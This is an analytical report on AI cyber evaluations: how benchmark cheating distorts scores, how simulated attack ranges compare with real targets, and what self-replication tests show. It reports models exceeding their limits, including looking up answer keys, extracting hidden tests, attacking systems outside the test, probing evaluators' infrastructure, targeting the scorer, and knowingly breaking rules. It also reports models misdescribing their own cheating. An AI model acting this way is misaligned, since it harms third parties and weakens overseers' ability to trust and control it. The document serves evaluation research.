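Attempt rates also depend heavily on the instructions. In Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 57 percent of the challenges with no rule against it, 30 percent with a short rule, and 9 percent with a list of prohibited actions and a warning of automatic failure. AISI's tasks come with rules, so its 14.1 percent for the same model may be consistent with the 57 percent.

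### What to do with the affected runs

Once evaluators have found the affected runs, they must decide how to count them. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 60, but looked up the answers to 10 of those 60.

| Treatment of the 10 look-ups | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 50 of 90 | 56% |

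The 60 percent score accurately estimates what the model can do unaided only if it would have solved all 10 tasks without the answers, and the 50 percent score only if it would have solved none. Leaving the 10 tasks out gives an accurate estimate only if the model would have solved them at the same rate as the other 90. That estimate may be too high if models look up answers mainly when they are stuck, or too low if they do so mainly to save effort.

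A better method is to close the leak and run the 10 tasks again, as Anthropic did for 11 BrowseComp problems. If the model then solved seven of them, its overall score would be 57 percent. But this takes time, and evaluators may not be able to close every leak.

Whether to count look-ups as failures also depends on the purpose of the test. When evaluators want to show that a model has a capability, counting them as failures prevents false successes from being used as evidence. But it can also make a model look less capable than it is, as the clean scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. Underestimating a model is the more serious error when evaluators want to rule out danger.

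With 100 tasks, the difference between the treatments is at most 10 points, but with other measures it can be much larger. METR (2026) tried to estimate the "50 percent time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent program. The model got answers from inside the test rather than from the internet, by exploiting flaws in the test environment, for example to learn about hidden tests or to extract hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

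| METR's treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how a few runs can have such a large effect. A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Suppose a model completes 90 percent of one-hour tasks. On the only ten 16-hour tasks, it completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate on the long tasks is 40 percent if the cheating runs count as failures, 57 percent if they are excluded and 70 percent if they count as successes.

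Suppose also that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. A curve through the two success rates then crosses 50 percent at about 10, 24 or 91 hours. Three runs change the estimate ninefold because no task is long enough to show where success actually drops to half. METR had a similar difficulty because leaving out the cheating runs removed all its data for several informative long tasks.

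METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Finding and closing leaks

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies contamination by the countermeasure it defeats. This is practical because each countermeasure blocks only some routes to the answers.

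Private tasks and new tasks protect against both kinds of contamination as long as no copy of the answers is public, but they do not help if the answer is in the test environment. New tasks also do not stay new for long. Lee and colleagues could use a live competition only while it lasted, so they could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error. Because each competition has different challenges, a change in scores between years may reflect the challenges rather than the models. Private tasks can be reused, but to test a commercial model, evaluators usually have to send the tasks to the company's servers.

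Some benchmark designers put a unique string of characters, often called a canary string, in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the documents that contain it. This works only if developers do so, and only for copies that include the string. A blog post explaining one of the answers probably will not include it. The string also gives no protection during the test. In the BrowseComp case, Claude Opus 4.6 found the string on its way to the answer key.

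Cutting off the internet prevents models from looking up answers online but can make a test less realistic. CAISI found that models mostly used the internet to install software, and on cyber tasks also to read documentation. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it will run coding tests offline and allow cyber tests to install software and reach a list of approved sites. AISI left internet access on in one set of simulated attacks because a capable human attacker would have it. A test of web research such as BrowseComp needs the internet, so evaluators can only block particular pages, and there may be other copies. The Decoder reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 could not open one copy of the answer file, it found another on Hugging Face.

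Evaluators can also paraphrase or extend the questions. If a model does much better on the original questions than on equally difficult new versions, it has probably memorised the originals. But a new version may be harder or easier by accident, and a model that has memorised the solution method may do equally well on both. Rewording also does little to stop a model from looking up answers. If evaluators rewrite the description of a hacking challenge but keep the same vulnerable program, the published walkthrough will still work.

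The easiest measure is to give models clear rules. Before its audit, CAISI had not told models that looking up Cybench flags or walkthroughs was forbidden. In Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment, the strictest warning reduced the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating. Runs with web look-ups fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which a model searched the test's own files for the answer rose from 15 to 20. In at most seven of those 20 runs, the model mentioned the rule before breaking it.

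Reviewing transcripts can catch what the other measures miss. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving each transcript to several AI reviewers, along with the intended solution and examples of cheating. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI's figures include cases averaging at least 5. People then checked the successful cases. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI reviewer overlooked evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a program that searched for suspicious commands and had a person review the cases still in dispute.

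Asking a model whether it cheated is not a good substitute for reviewing its actions. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Even a perfect review of a model's actions would not detect an answer it remembered from training.

Evaluators can estimate how prone a model is to taking shortcuts by giving it impossible tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues describe *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which contains versions of coding tasks that a model can pass only by violating the specification, so every pass is a shortcut. The results do not show which of the model's successes on ordinary tasks also came from shortcuts.

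Removing one shortcut may also reveal others. The AI developer Poolside found that its model was getting solutions to a coding test from the software's recorded history. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, it reports that removing the history was easy, but further review revealed several more layers of shortcuts. Changing the benchmark alone could not prevent the deepest of them.

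### What outsiders can check

Keeping a test private keeps its answers away from models, but also makes its results harder for critics to check. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that models could find later repairs in the software's recorded history. Because the transcripts were public, they could work out how much this had affected the published rankings. With a private test, readers usually have to trust the evaluator's own review. AISI's statement that no model successfully cheated in its published results may well be right, but outsiders can't confirm it without the transcripts.

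Publishing everything would spoil the test, because the tasks and solutions could end up in the training data of later models. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. If evaluators cannot share any transcripts, they can at least describe the test settings and how they looked for cheating. Designers could give solutions only to people who ask for them.

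Companies often report even less about cyber tests. Kouremetis and colleagues read the published reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies evaluate cyber capabilities, and none of the four reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic had described Cybench as saturated because Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly perfectly on it. For the next version of the model, Anthropic removed cheating runs from its software engineering results but did not report doing the same for its cyber results.

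METR, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

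## Is finding the answer, rather than working it out, ever evidence of danger?

Even when evaluators reject a copied answer, the run may contain evidence of danger. A real attacker might be able to look up the same answer and do harm with it. The way the model obtained the answer may also show how it behaves when it can't reach its goal by permitted means.

### The dispute over published vulnerabilities

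When researchers find a security flaw in a program, they normally tell its maker, who releases a fix, called a patch. Many flaws then get an entry in a public database, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Users may take weeks to install the patch, and until they do, attackers can use the flaw against them. Security specialists call a publicly known flaw a one-day or N-day vulnerability, and a flaw the maker does not yet know about a zero-day.

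*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) claimed that an AI agent could exploit such published flaws without human help. The researchers collected 15 flaws, mostly in open-source web software, and recreated the vulnerable systems in an isolated environment. Their agent was GPT-4 with a terminal, a web browser, a search tool and a code interpreter. It had five attempts at each flaw, and the researchers checked by hand whether it had succeeded.

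With the CVE description, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 percent) at least once, and 40 percent of its attempts succeeded. Without the description, it exploited one (7 percent). Nine other models exploited none, even with the description. An attempt cost $3.52 on average, or about $8.80 per success, compared with an estimated $25 for a human expert's time.

The agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. It is unlikely to have memorised them, but it could search the web. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, replied that working exploits for 11 of the flaws were already online. Most were only a few lines long, and the flaws' entries in the official US vulnerability database linked to them. He concluded that the agent had probably found and combined existing code.

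The published results could not settle the dispute. GPT-4 could have used the CVE descriptions to work out exploits or to search for existing ones, and either would explain the fall from 13 successes to one. Rohlf proposed separating the two explanations by giving the model the description but no web search. He tried this with one flaw, and GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits included.

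One failure is little evidence about the other 14 flaws. At least two of the agent's 13 successes must also have involved flaws for which Rohlf had found no public exploit. But he could not check what the agent had done, because Fang and colleagues had not released its code or outputs. They also withheld their prompts, which they said was at OpenAI's request.

### Reusing known flaws or finding new ones

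Even if Rohlf was right that the agent looked up the exploit every time it succeeded, the result could still be relevant to danger. Fang and colleagues were imitating an attacker who has the internet and a list of unpatched systems. That attacker could use a published exploit, so finding one is part of the task. The harm to the victim would be the same whether the agent invented the exploit or copied it.

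The agent would still have to provide uplift. Rohlf doubted that it did, because many existing tools automate parts of an attack. Fang and colleagues reported that two free vulnerability scanners found none of the flaws, but they could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, and such scanners do not carry out attacks by themselves. It would be more useful to compare the agent with unskilled people using a search engine, as in the uplift trials in biology.

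If the concern is that models will discover flaws nobody knows about, copying a published exploit is no evidence of that ability. An intermediate threat is that models will exploit flaws that are public but have no published working exploit. Once a flaw is patched, an attacker can locate it by comparing the program before and after the change. Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take specialists a long time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

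| Threat | What the attacker can look up | Should copying an exploit count as a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Using published exploits on unpatched systems | The flaw and a working exploit | Yes, though the model may add little to existing tools |
| Exploiting a known flaw before an exploit is public | The patch and perhaps a description | No |
| Discovering new flaws | General techniques | No |

A test can allow web searches without making its answers available. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), agents assess whether vulnerabilities in software components are exploitable. They can search for background information, but security experts determined the correct answers themselves and did not publish them online.

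### What later tests have shown

*CVE-Bench* (2025), a larger test of 40 published flaws in web applications, all rated critical, produced much lower success rates than Fang and colleagues had found. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), the best early results were 12.5 percent with a description of the flaw and 10 percent without one. By February 2026, OpenAI reported 90 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI used the benchmark's original version, in which later auditors found validity problems, so some of the increase may not reflect better hacking.

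Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test closer to the one Rohlf had asked for. They gave models 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, but no internet access and no written description of the flaws. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight, and Claude Opus 4.8 for two. The tests used Firefox's JavaScript engine by itself, so the exploits did not have to defeat the whole browser.

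They also tested 21 flaws in Windows that became public after the models' training data ended. The models had Microsoft's short advisories and the compiled programs from before and after each patch, but again no internet access. Mythos Preview built complete exploits for eight of the flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000 each, and the other models built none. Mythos Preview could not have looked these exploits up or remembered them from training. Xiao and colleagues calculate that it would have finished each of the eight before Windows' automatic update service delivered the patch to any of the computers that the service manages.

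Anthropic was testing its own models, but an outside benchmark gave a similar result. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Agents received the patch but no working exploit. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, ran code of its choosing in 18 cases. Among the eight public models, only GPT-5.5 did so, for one flaw, and only when it used OpenAI's own agent program.

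Rohlf may still have been right about GPT-4. He limited his conclusion to the models of the time, and by 2026 at least one model could build exploits it had no chance to copy.

Memory can still make such results hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on *ExploitBench*. On one task, however, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different known flaw that it remembered, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. This would serve an attacker just as well, but it is weak evidence that the model can solve an unfamiliar problem.

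OpenAI warned that earlier exposure to known flaws might have inflated Astra's score, and built another test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

Discovery matters most for OpenAI's highest risk level, Critical. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or by carrying out new kinds of attack on them. A perfect score on known flaws cannot show that a model can do either, so OpenAI also had Astra investigate real software. It rated Astra Critical after the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system.

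Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test that also comes closer to measuring discovery, because it uses current products with no planted flaw or prepared route. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the hardest tier.

### An invalid score can come with an informative transcript

CAISI judges whether a solution is valid by whether it fits the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, noted when publishing this definition that a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions is a separate issue, with implications for real-world use. An evaluator may therefore have to reject a run as a measurement of hacking skill but keep it as an observation of behaviour.

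A model that reads a public walkthrough despite a clear rule against it shows that it will sometimes break a rule to finish a task, although reading the walkthrough takes little skill. If nobody told the model not to read it, the model did what many people would do and harmed no one.

Attacking a system outside the test is evidence of both what an AI can do and what it tends to do. If the attack succeeds, it may be better evidence of hacking ability than finding the flag, because nobody built the target to be broken into. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test broke into the company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the agents kept working together after they had found the answers and turned their attention to the system that would score them.

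AISI described a simpler case the same month. It had accidentally misconfigured a hacking task so that no solution existed. The model kept trying, went beyond the practice environment, and tried to gain access to AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

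That task cannot measure the intended skill. Dangerous and harmless models both fail an impossible task, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. A pass would show only that the model found a shortcut or the grader made a mistake.

The transcript is much more useful. It shows that the model could devise and attempt an attack outside its task, and did so without anyone prompting it to cheat. It does not show that the model could break into a well-protected system, because the attempt failed. A single case also cannot show how often a model would behave this way.

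### Would the same thing happen outside a test?

A model's behaviour on an impossible task may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but a second incident suggests that impossibility is not the whole explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in late July 2026 in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Some of the prompts led agents to the false conclusion that no permitted solution existed, but in other runs agents took unauthorised actions despite having the instructions they needed.

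Pressure does seem to affect how often such behaviour occurs. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in an environment that other models simulated, where it could not reach any real system. In results OpenAI published with the model, Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). In a separate simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it was flagged 34 times for more serious misbehaviour, or about once every 1,600 tasks.

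The two rates measure different kinds of behaviour, so the gap between them only roughly indicates the effect of pressure. Still, evaluators should not assume that a rate from a stressful test will apply to everyday work. Even the lower rate would mean about six serious flags in every 10,000 tasks.

Models may also act differently because they suspect a test. Gooding reports that Astra often recognised that its environment might be simulated. If it attacked because it thought nothing was real, the result is weaker evidence about what it would do to real targets. But that explanation would not be entirely reassuring, because AISI warned that other models had taken unauthorised actions in real environments after wrongly concluding they were simulated.

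### Did the models understand the rules?

Some apparent rule-breaking may come from misunderstanding. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models often described the actions as allowed. According to OpenAI, the task prompt in the July incident named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But it did not explain how agents could use the internet, and AISI had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people.

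As with look-ups, clear rules made a large difference. When AISI explicitly prohibited internet use in the Astra simulation, attacks on outside projects fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. For judging whether a model will knowingly break a rule, the two runs with attacks despite the ban matter more than the 60 without a clear ban.

Misunderstanding does not explain every case. AISI found written reasoning in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. In Astra runs chosen as likely to lead to violations, the model tried to ask for permission 81 percent of the time. But in 27 percent of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising them as automated.

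An attack does the same harm to its victim whether the model misread its instructions or ignored them. The difference matters more for prevention, because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but may not stop a model that understood the rules and ignored them.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

AISI found no clear relationship between how capable its five models were and how often they tried to cheat. NIST cites an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more on impossible versions of common benchmarks. But OpenAI reports that Astra, which is more capable than Sol, received roughly half as many serious flags in the coding simulation.

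Five models are too few to rule out a relationship between capability and cheating, because a correlation in a sample that small would have to be about 0.88 or higher to be statistically significant by the usual standard. But since the results conflict, evaluators have no basis for treating frequent cheating as a sign of high capability. AISI suspects that the cheating rate depends heavily on how developers train a model, including how they train it to follow instructions.

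Cheating is still relevant to danger, but evaluators have to assess a model's disposition separately from its ability. AISI's overall rate measures disposition only roughly, because it counts both searching for a solution online and attacking a system outside the test. Two models with the same rate could behave very differently.

The consequences can also grow while the rate of attacks stays the same. Suppose two models each attack an outside system in one of every 100 runs. If the weaker model succeeds in 10 percent of its attacks and the stronger one in 90 percent, then over 1,000 runs each, the weaker model would break in about once and the stronger one about nine times.

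## When is a simulated attack too easy to stand for a real one?

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the target. In a test, evaluators choose the target and usually make it easier to attack than a real one. Five simplifications are worth checking for in any test of hacking or of a model's ability to operate by itself.

| Simplification | What happens outside the test |
|---|---|
| The model knows the target has a flaw | There may be no usable flaw, and a search may turn up only false alarms |
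| The evaluators show the model where the flaw is | The attacker has to find it in a large amount of sound code |
| Nobody defends the target | Staff or security software may notice the attack and respond |
| The evaluators supply the resources | The attacker has to obtain computers, money, accounts or access |
| The scorer accepts an easier result | Only the intended result is of use to the attacker |

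A test with one of these simplifications may still be fair. Some real networks have no defenders, and some criminals buy access that others have already gained. A simplification is a problem only if it doesn't hold for the threat under discussion.

### A network nobody defends

In AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, a model must complete 32 steps to take over "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A month later, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

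The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still get six or more of the nine successes by chance about 18 percent of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before.

AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once someone had given it access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In the exercise, the model starts with access to a network that has no active defenders or defensive software, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds another limit, that the designers deliberately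 built a route through the network. By then, more than a few exceptional models could finish the exercise. Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release, finished it once in 10 attempts, and the best closed models finished it 6 and 7 times.

These limits hardly matter for some threats. A criminal who can try thousands of companies will pick ones that nobody is monitoring, so the range may represent that criminal's victims quite well. It is much less representative of a bank with a security team on duty all night.

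### What happened when testers added defences

"Defended" can mean that the network is hard to break into, or that someone responds to the break-in. Two later tests examined these separately.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, sent an AI attacker into the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender that could strengthen the machines and respond to intrusions. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when it was alone and none against the best defensive arrangement. In a military exercise, it went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. The defender helped less in a simulated company, where the attacker's progress slowed to a third and the number of machines it took fell from 11 to about 6.

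The defender's quality mattered as well as its presence. A smaller model defending the same company noticed the attacker ten times faster, but it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work for companies that sell security AI and cyber exercises, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. They argue that such ranges will stay difficult because attackers and defenders improve together. If so, the score becomes harder to interpret. An attacker's success rate may fall from one year to the next because the defender got better, even though the attacker has become more dangerous to everyone who hasn't bought a better defender. A real company also has to keep its services running for staff and customers, which limits how much a defender can lock down.

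AISI instead made the network itself harder. Its Zero Energy range, whose results it published in December 2026, imitates a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberately planted attack path. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range's protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automatic protection software. GPT-6 Astra and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still took control in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

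The network still had no cloud services, no real users, and no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the design, said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. The objection that models only beat networks designed to be easy to attack has therefore weakened considerably since April, though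 the objection about defenders who respond has not. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that response can make a large difference, but they published before either Astra model existed.

### A flaw the model doesn't have to find

When Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in important software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in another system, FreeBSD. Within days, Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, a company that finds flaws with its own system and a variety of models.

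Fort isolated the single function that contained each flaw, explained its role, and asked eight models to assess it. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model gave a full explanation, most of the others gave a partial one, and one rated the code secure.

A reader then tried one of these models on the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the check on seven models and published the results. The models flagged the flawed function in 20 of 20 runs and the repaired one in 13 of 19, and only one model was right every time. Pooled across models, a report of a flaw was only about 1.5 times as likely for the flawed function as for the repaired one.

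If a model knows the target has a flaw, it can get full marks by always answering "vulnerable". In a real search, nearly all the code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them seriously flawed, and a model always flags the flawed function but also flags 5 percent of the sound ones. Someone would have to sort through about 500 false alarms to find the real flaw. Repaired functions look a lot like flawed ones, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code may be well below Fort's 13 in 19, but even a low rate would create a lot of work in a program that size.

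In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, also a security company, tested how much the location had helped. It gave five models either the whole file or only the relevant function, with eight runs in each condition. The table shows four of the models and counts a run as a success only if the model's main finding was the right function and the model also identified a substantial part of how the flaw works. The second requirement is needed because a model shown only one function could hardly name the wrong one.

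| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | At least 7 of 8 |

The zeros slightly understate how well Opus 4.6 did on the FreeBSD file, because in seven of the eight runs it reached the right function after first proposing a different flaw. Even so, knowing the location made a very large difference for three of the four models. The whole-file test was also simplified, because Semgrep had already picked the right file and told the models to find "the vulnerability" in it.

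Fort had acknowledged most of this. He called his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and some of his prompts contained hints about what to consider. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticizes how much context the small models received. Fort answers that the model doesn't need to do the searching alone. A well-designed program can divide up the code, pass each piece to a cheap model and check the model's reports, and he says that Anthropic's own set-up also ranks files and validates findings.

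That is a reasonable argument about what attackers and defenders can build, but it changes the claim from one about models to one about whole systems. Testing it requires running the whole system, which AISLE's *System Over Model* says the company did. The paper reports that a simple scanner using small models found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. Finding an already famous flaw is weak evidence, because the scanner's designers know what it should find. AISLE's report of new flaws, which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed, is more convincing. Comparing the scanner with Mythos Preview would also require knowing how many false reports each produced per confirmed flaw, at the same cost and on the same code.

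Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance at turning known flaws into working attacks, but much less evidence of a large advance at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations rose to 262 percent above its 2025 level in May, but Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI suspects that the model's advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Fort's original tests of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws could not have detected this advantage because they included no code without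 flaws. He had also given more than 25 models a short piece of safe code that looks vulnerable. Some small models judged it correctly while many larger ones did not, but he did not test Mythos Preview on it.

### Resources the model doesn't have to obtain

Tests of autonomy often leave out a different part of the problem. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University claimed that two AI systems, built on openly available models from Meta and Alibaba, had crossed a "self-replicating red line". Each system had to create a separate running copy of itself without human help. The system built on Meta's model succeeded in 50 percent of trials, and the one built on Alibaba's succeeded in 90 percent.

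The result showed that models of that period could carry out the technical steps, including fixing problems along the way. But the model's files were already on a computer powerful enough to run them, and copying a program under those conditions is a routine administrative job. The phrase "red line" refers to the fear that a model will spread where nobody wants it. To do that, a model would have to get its own files out of a company's systems, pay for or steal expensive computers, and keep the copies running while people tried to shut them down.

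AISI's benchmark RepliBench, published in April 2025, aims to detect replication abilities as they emerge. It divides replication into obtaining resources, taking a copy of the model's files, installing the copy on new computers and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 for the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent computers from cloud providers and copy files past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves.

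The two studies are compatible. The Fudan researchers tested a step that had become easy and described it with a phrase that suggests the whole process. RepliBench shows where the obstacles are, but it also simplifies. It allows ten attempts, which is generous because a model that fails an identity check outside a test may not get nine more. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. RepliBench also tests the parts separately, which leaves open whether a model could do them all in sequence. Both studies used models that are now far behind the frontier, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

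### A result that is easier than the intended one

CVE-Bench, the test built on 40 published flaws in web applications, shows how a scorer can accept too much. A model gets full credit for achieving any one of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files or gaining extra privileges. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's version uses 34 of the applications and gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. Because the scorer checks only the outcome, a model can pass without using the intended flaw. Models have passed some tasks this way, much as they passed tasks in CAISI's internal benchmark by crashing the server.

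When a model passes a simulated attack without using the intended flaw, the strength of the evidence depends on what it did instead. If it found a different flaw that exposes the protected files, an attacker could use that flaw just as well, and the pass is good evidence of hacking ability. If it found a weakness in how the testers built the exercise, the pass shows very little, because no real application has that weakness. Both passes get an outcome score of 1, so evaluators have to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

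Other benchmarks also check how a model got its result. CyberGym tests whether models can crash programs using 1,507 historical flaws, and a crash counts only if it no longer happens after the flaw is repaired. That rule makes a large difference, because Anthropic found that leading models can crash the programs more than 95 percent of the time if any crash counts. But the rule can also be unfair. Epoch AI observes that the instructions don't make it very clear that the model must use the given flaw, so a model may fail even if it followed a reasonable reading of them.

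### When the test is harder than reality

The same benchmark can be too easy in one respect and too hard in another. Epoch AI estimates that about 5 percent of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The problem is bigger in ExploitGym, where models try to turn each of 898 known flaws into full control of a program. Its designers estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow full control. If the true figure is 65 percent, a model that scores 50 percent has solved about 77 percent of the solvable tasks.

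Tests with small token budgets also understate what models can do. AISI still uses a 2.5-million-token limit and a simple agent program when it estimates how long a task models can complete, so that results stay comparable over the years. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it always solved the sixth too. On the ranges, where AISI allows 100 million tokens, performance was still rising when the models reached the cap.

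A model can also fail for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested. Cooling Tower was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to it. AISI noted that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, since it never reached any. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI adds that when a model stalls partway through a range, the record of its progress does not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

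A range with no defenders makes an attack too easy and a tight token budget makes it too hard, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. An extra 100 million tokens might help an attacker a great deal against a static network and not at all against a security team that disconnects the attacker in the first hour.

### Changing one simplification at a time

Researchers can find out how much a result depends on a simplification by removing it, keeping everything else the same, and running the test again. Semgrep did this with location, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did it with defenders. Fang and colleagues did something similar in 2024, when GPT-4's successes fell from 13 to one without the descriptions of the flaws. Comparing The Last Ones with Zero Energy is much less informative, because AISI changed the layout, the protections and the planted route together, so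 nobody can tell which change stopped GPT-5.6 Sol.

Comparing a model's success with and without a simplification requires enough runs. If a model succeeds with the simplification and then fails ten times in a row without it, its true success rate without it could still be as high as 26 percent, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time. A model that nearly always succeeds both with and without the simplification may still depend on it in ways that only a harder task would reveal.

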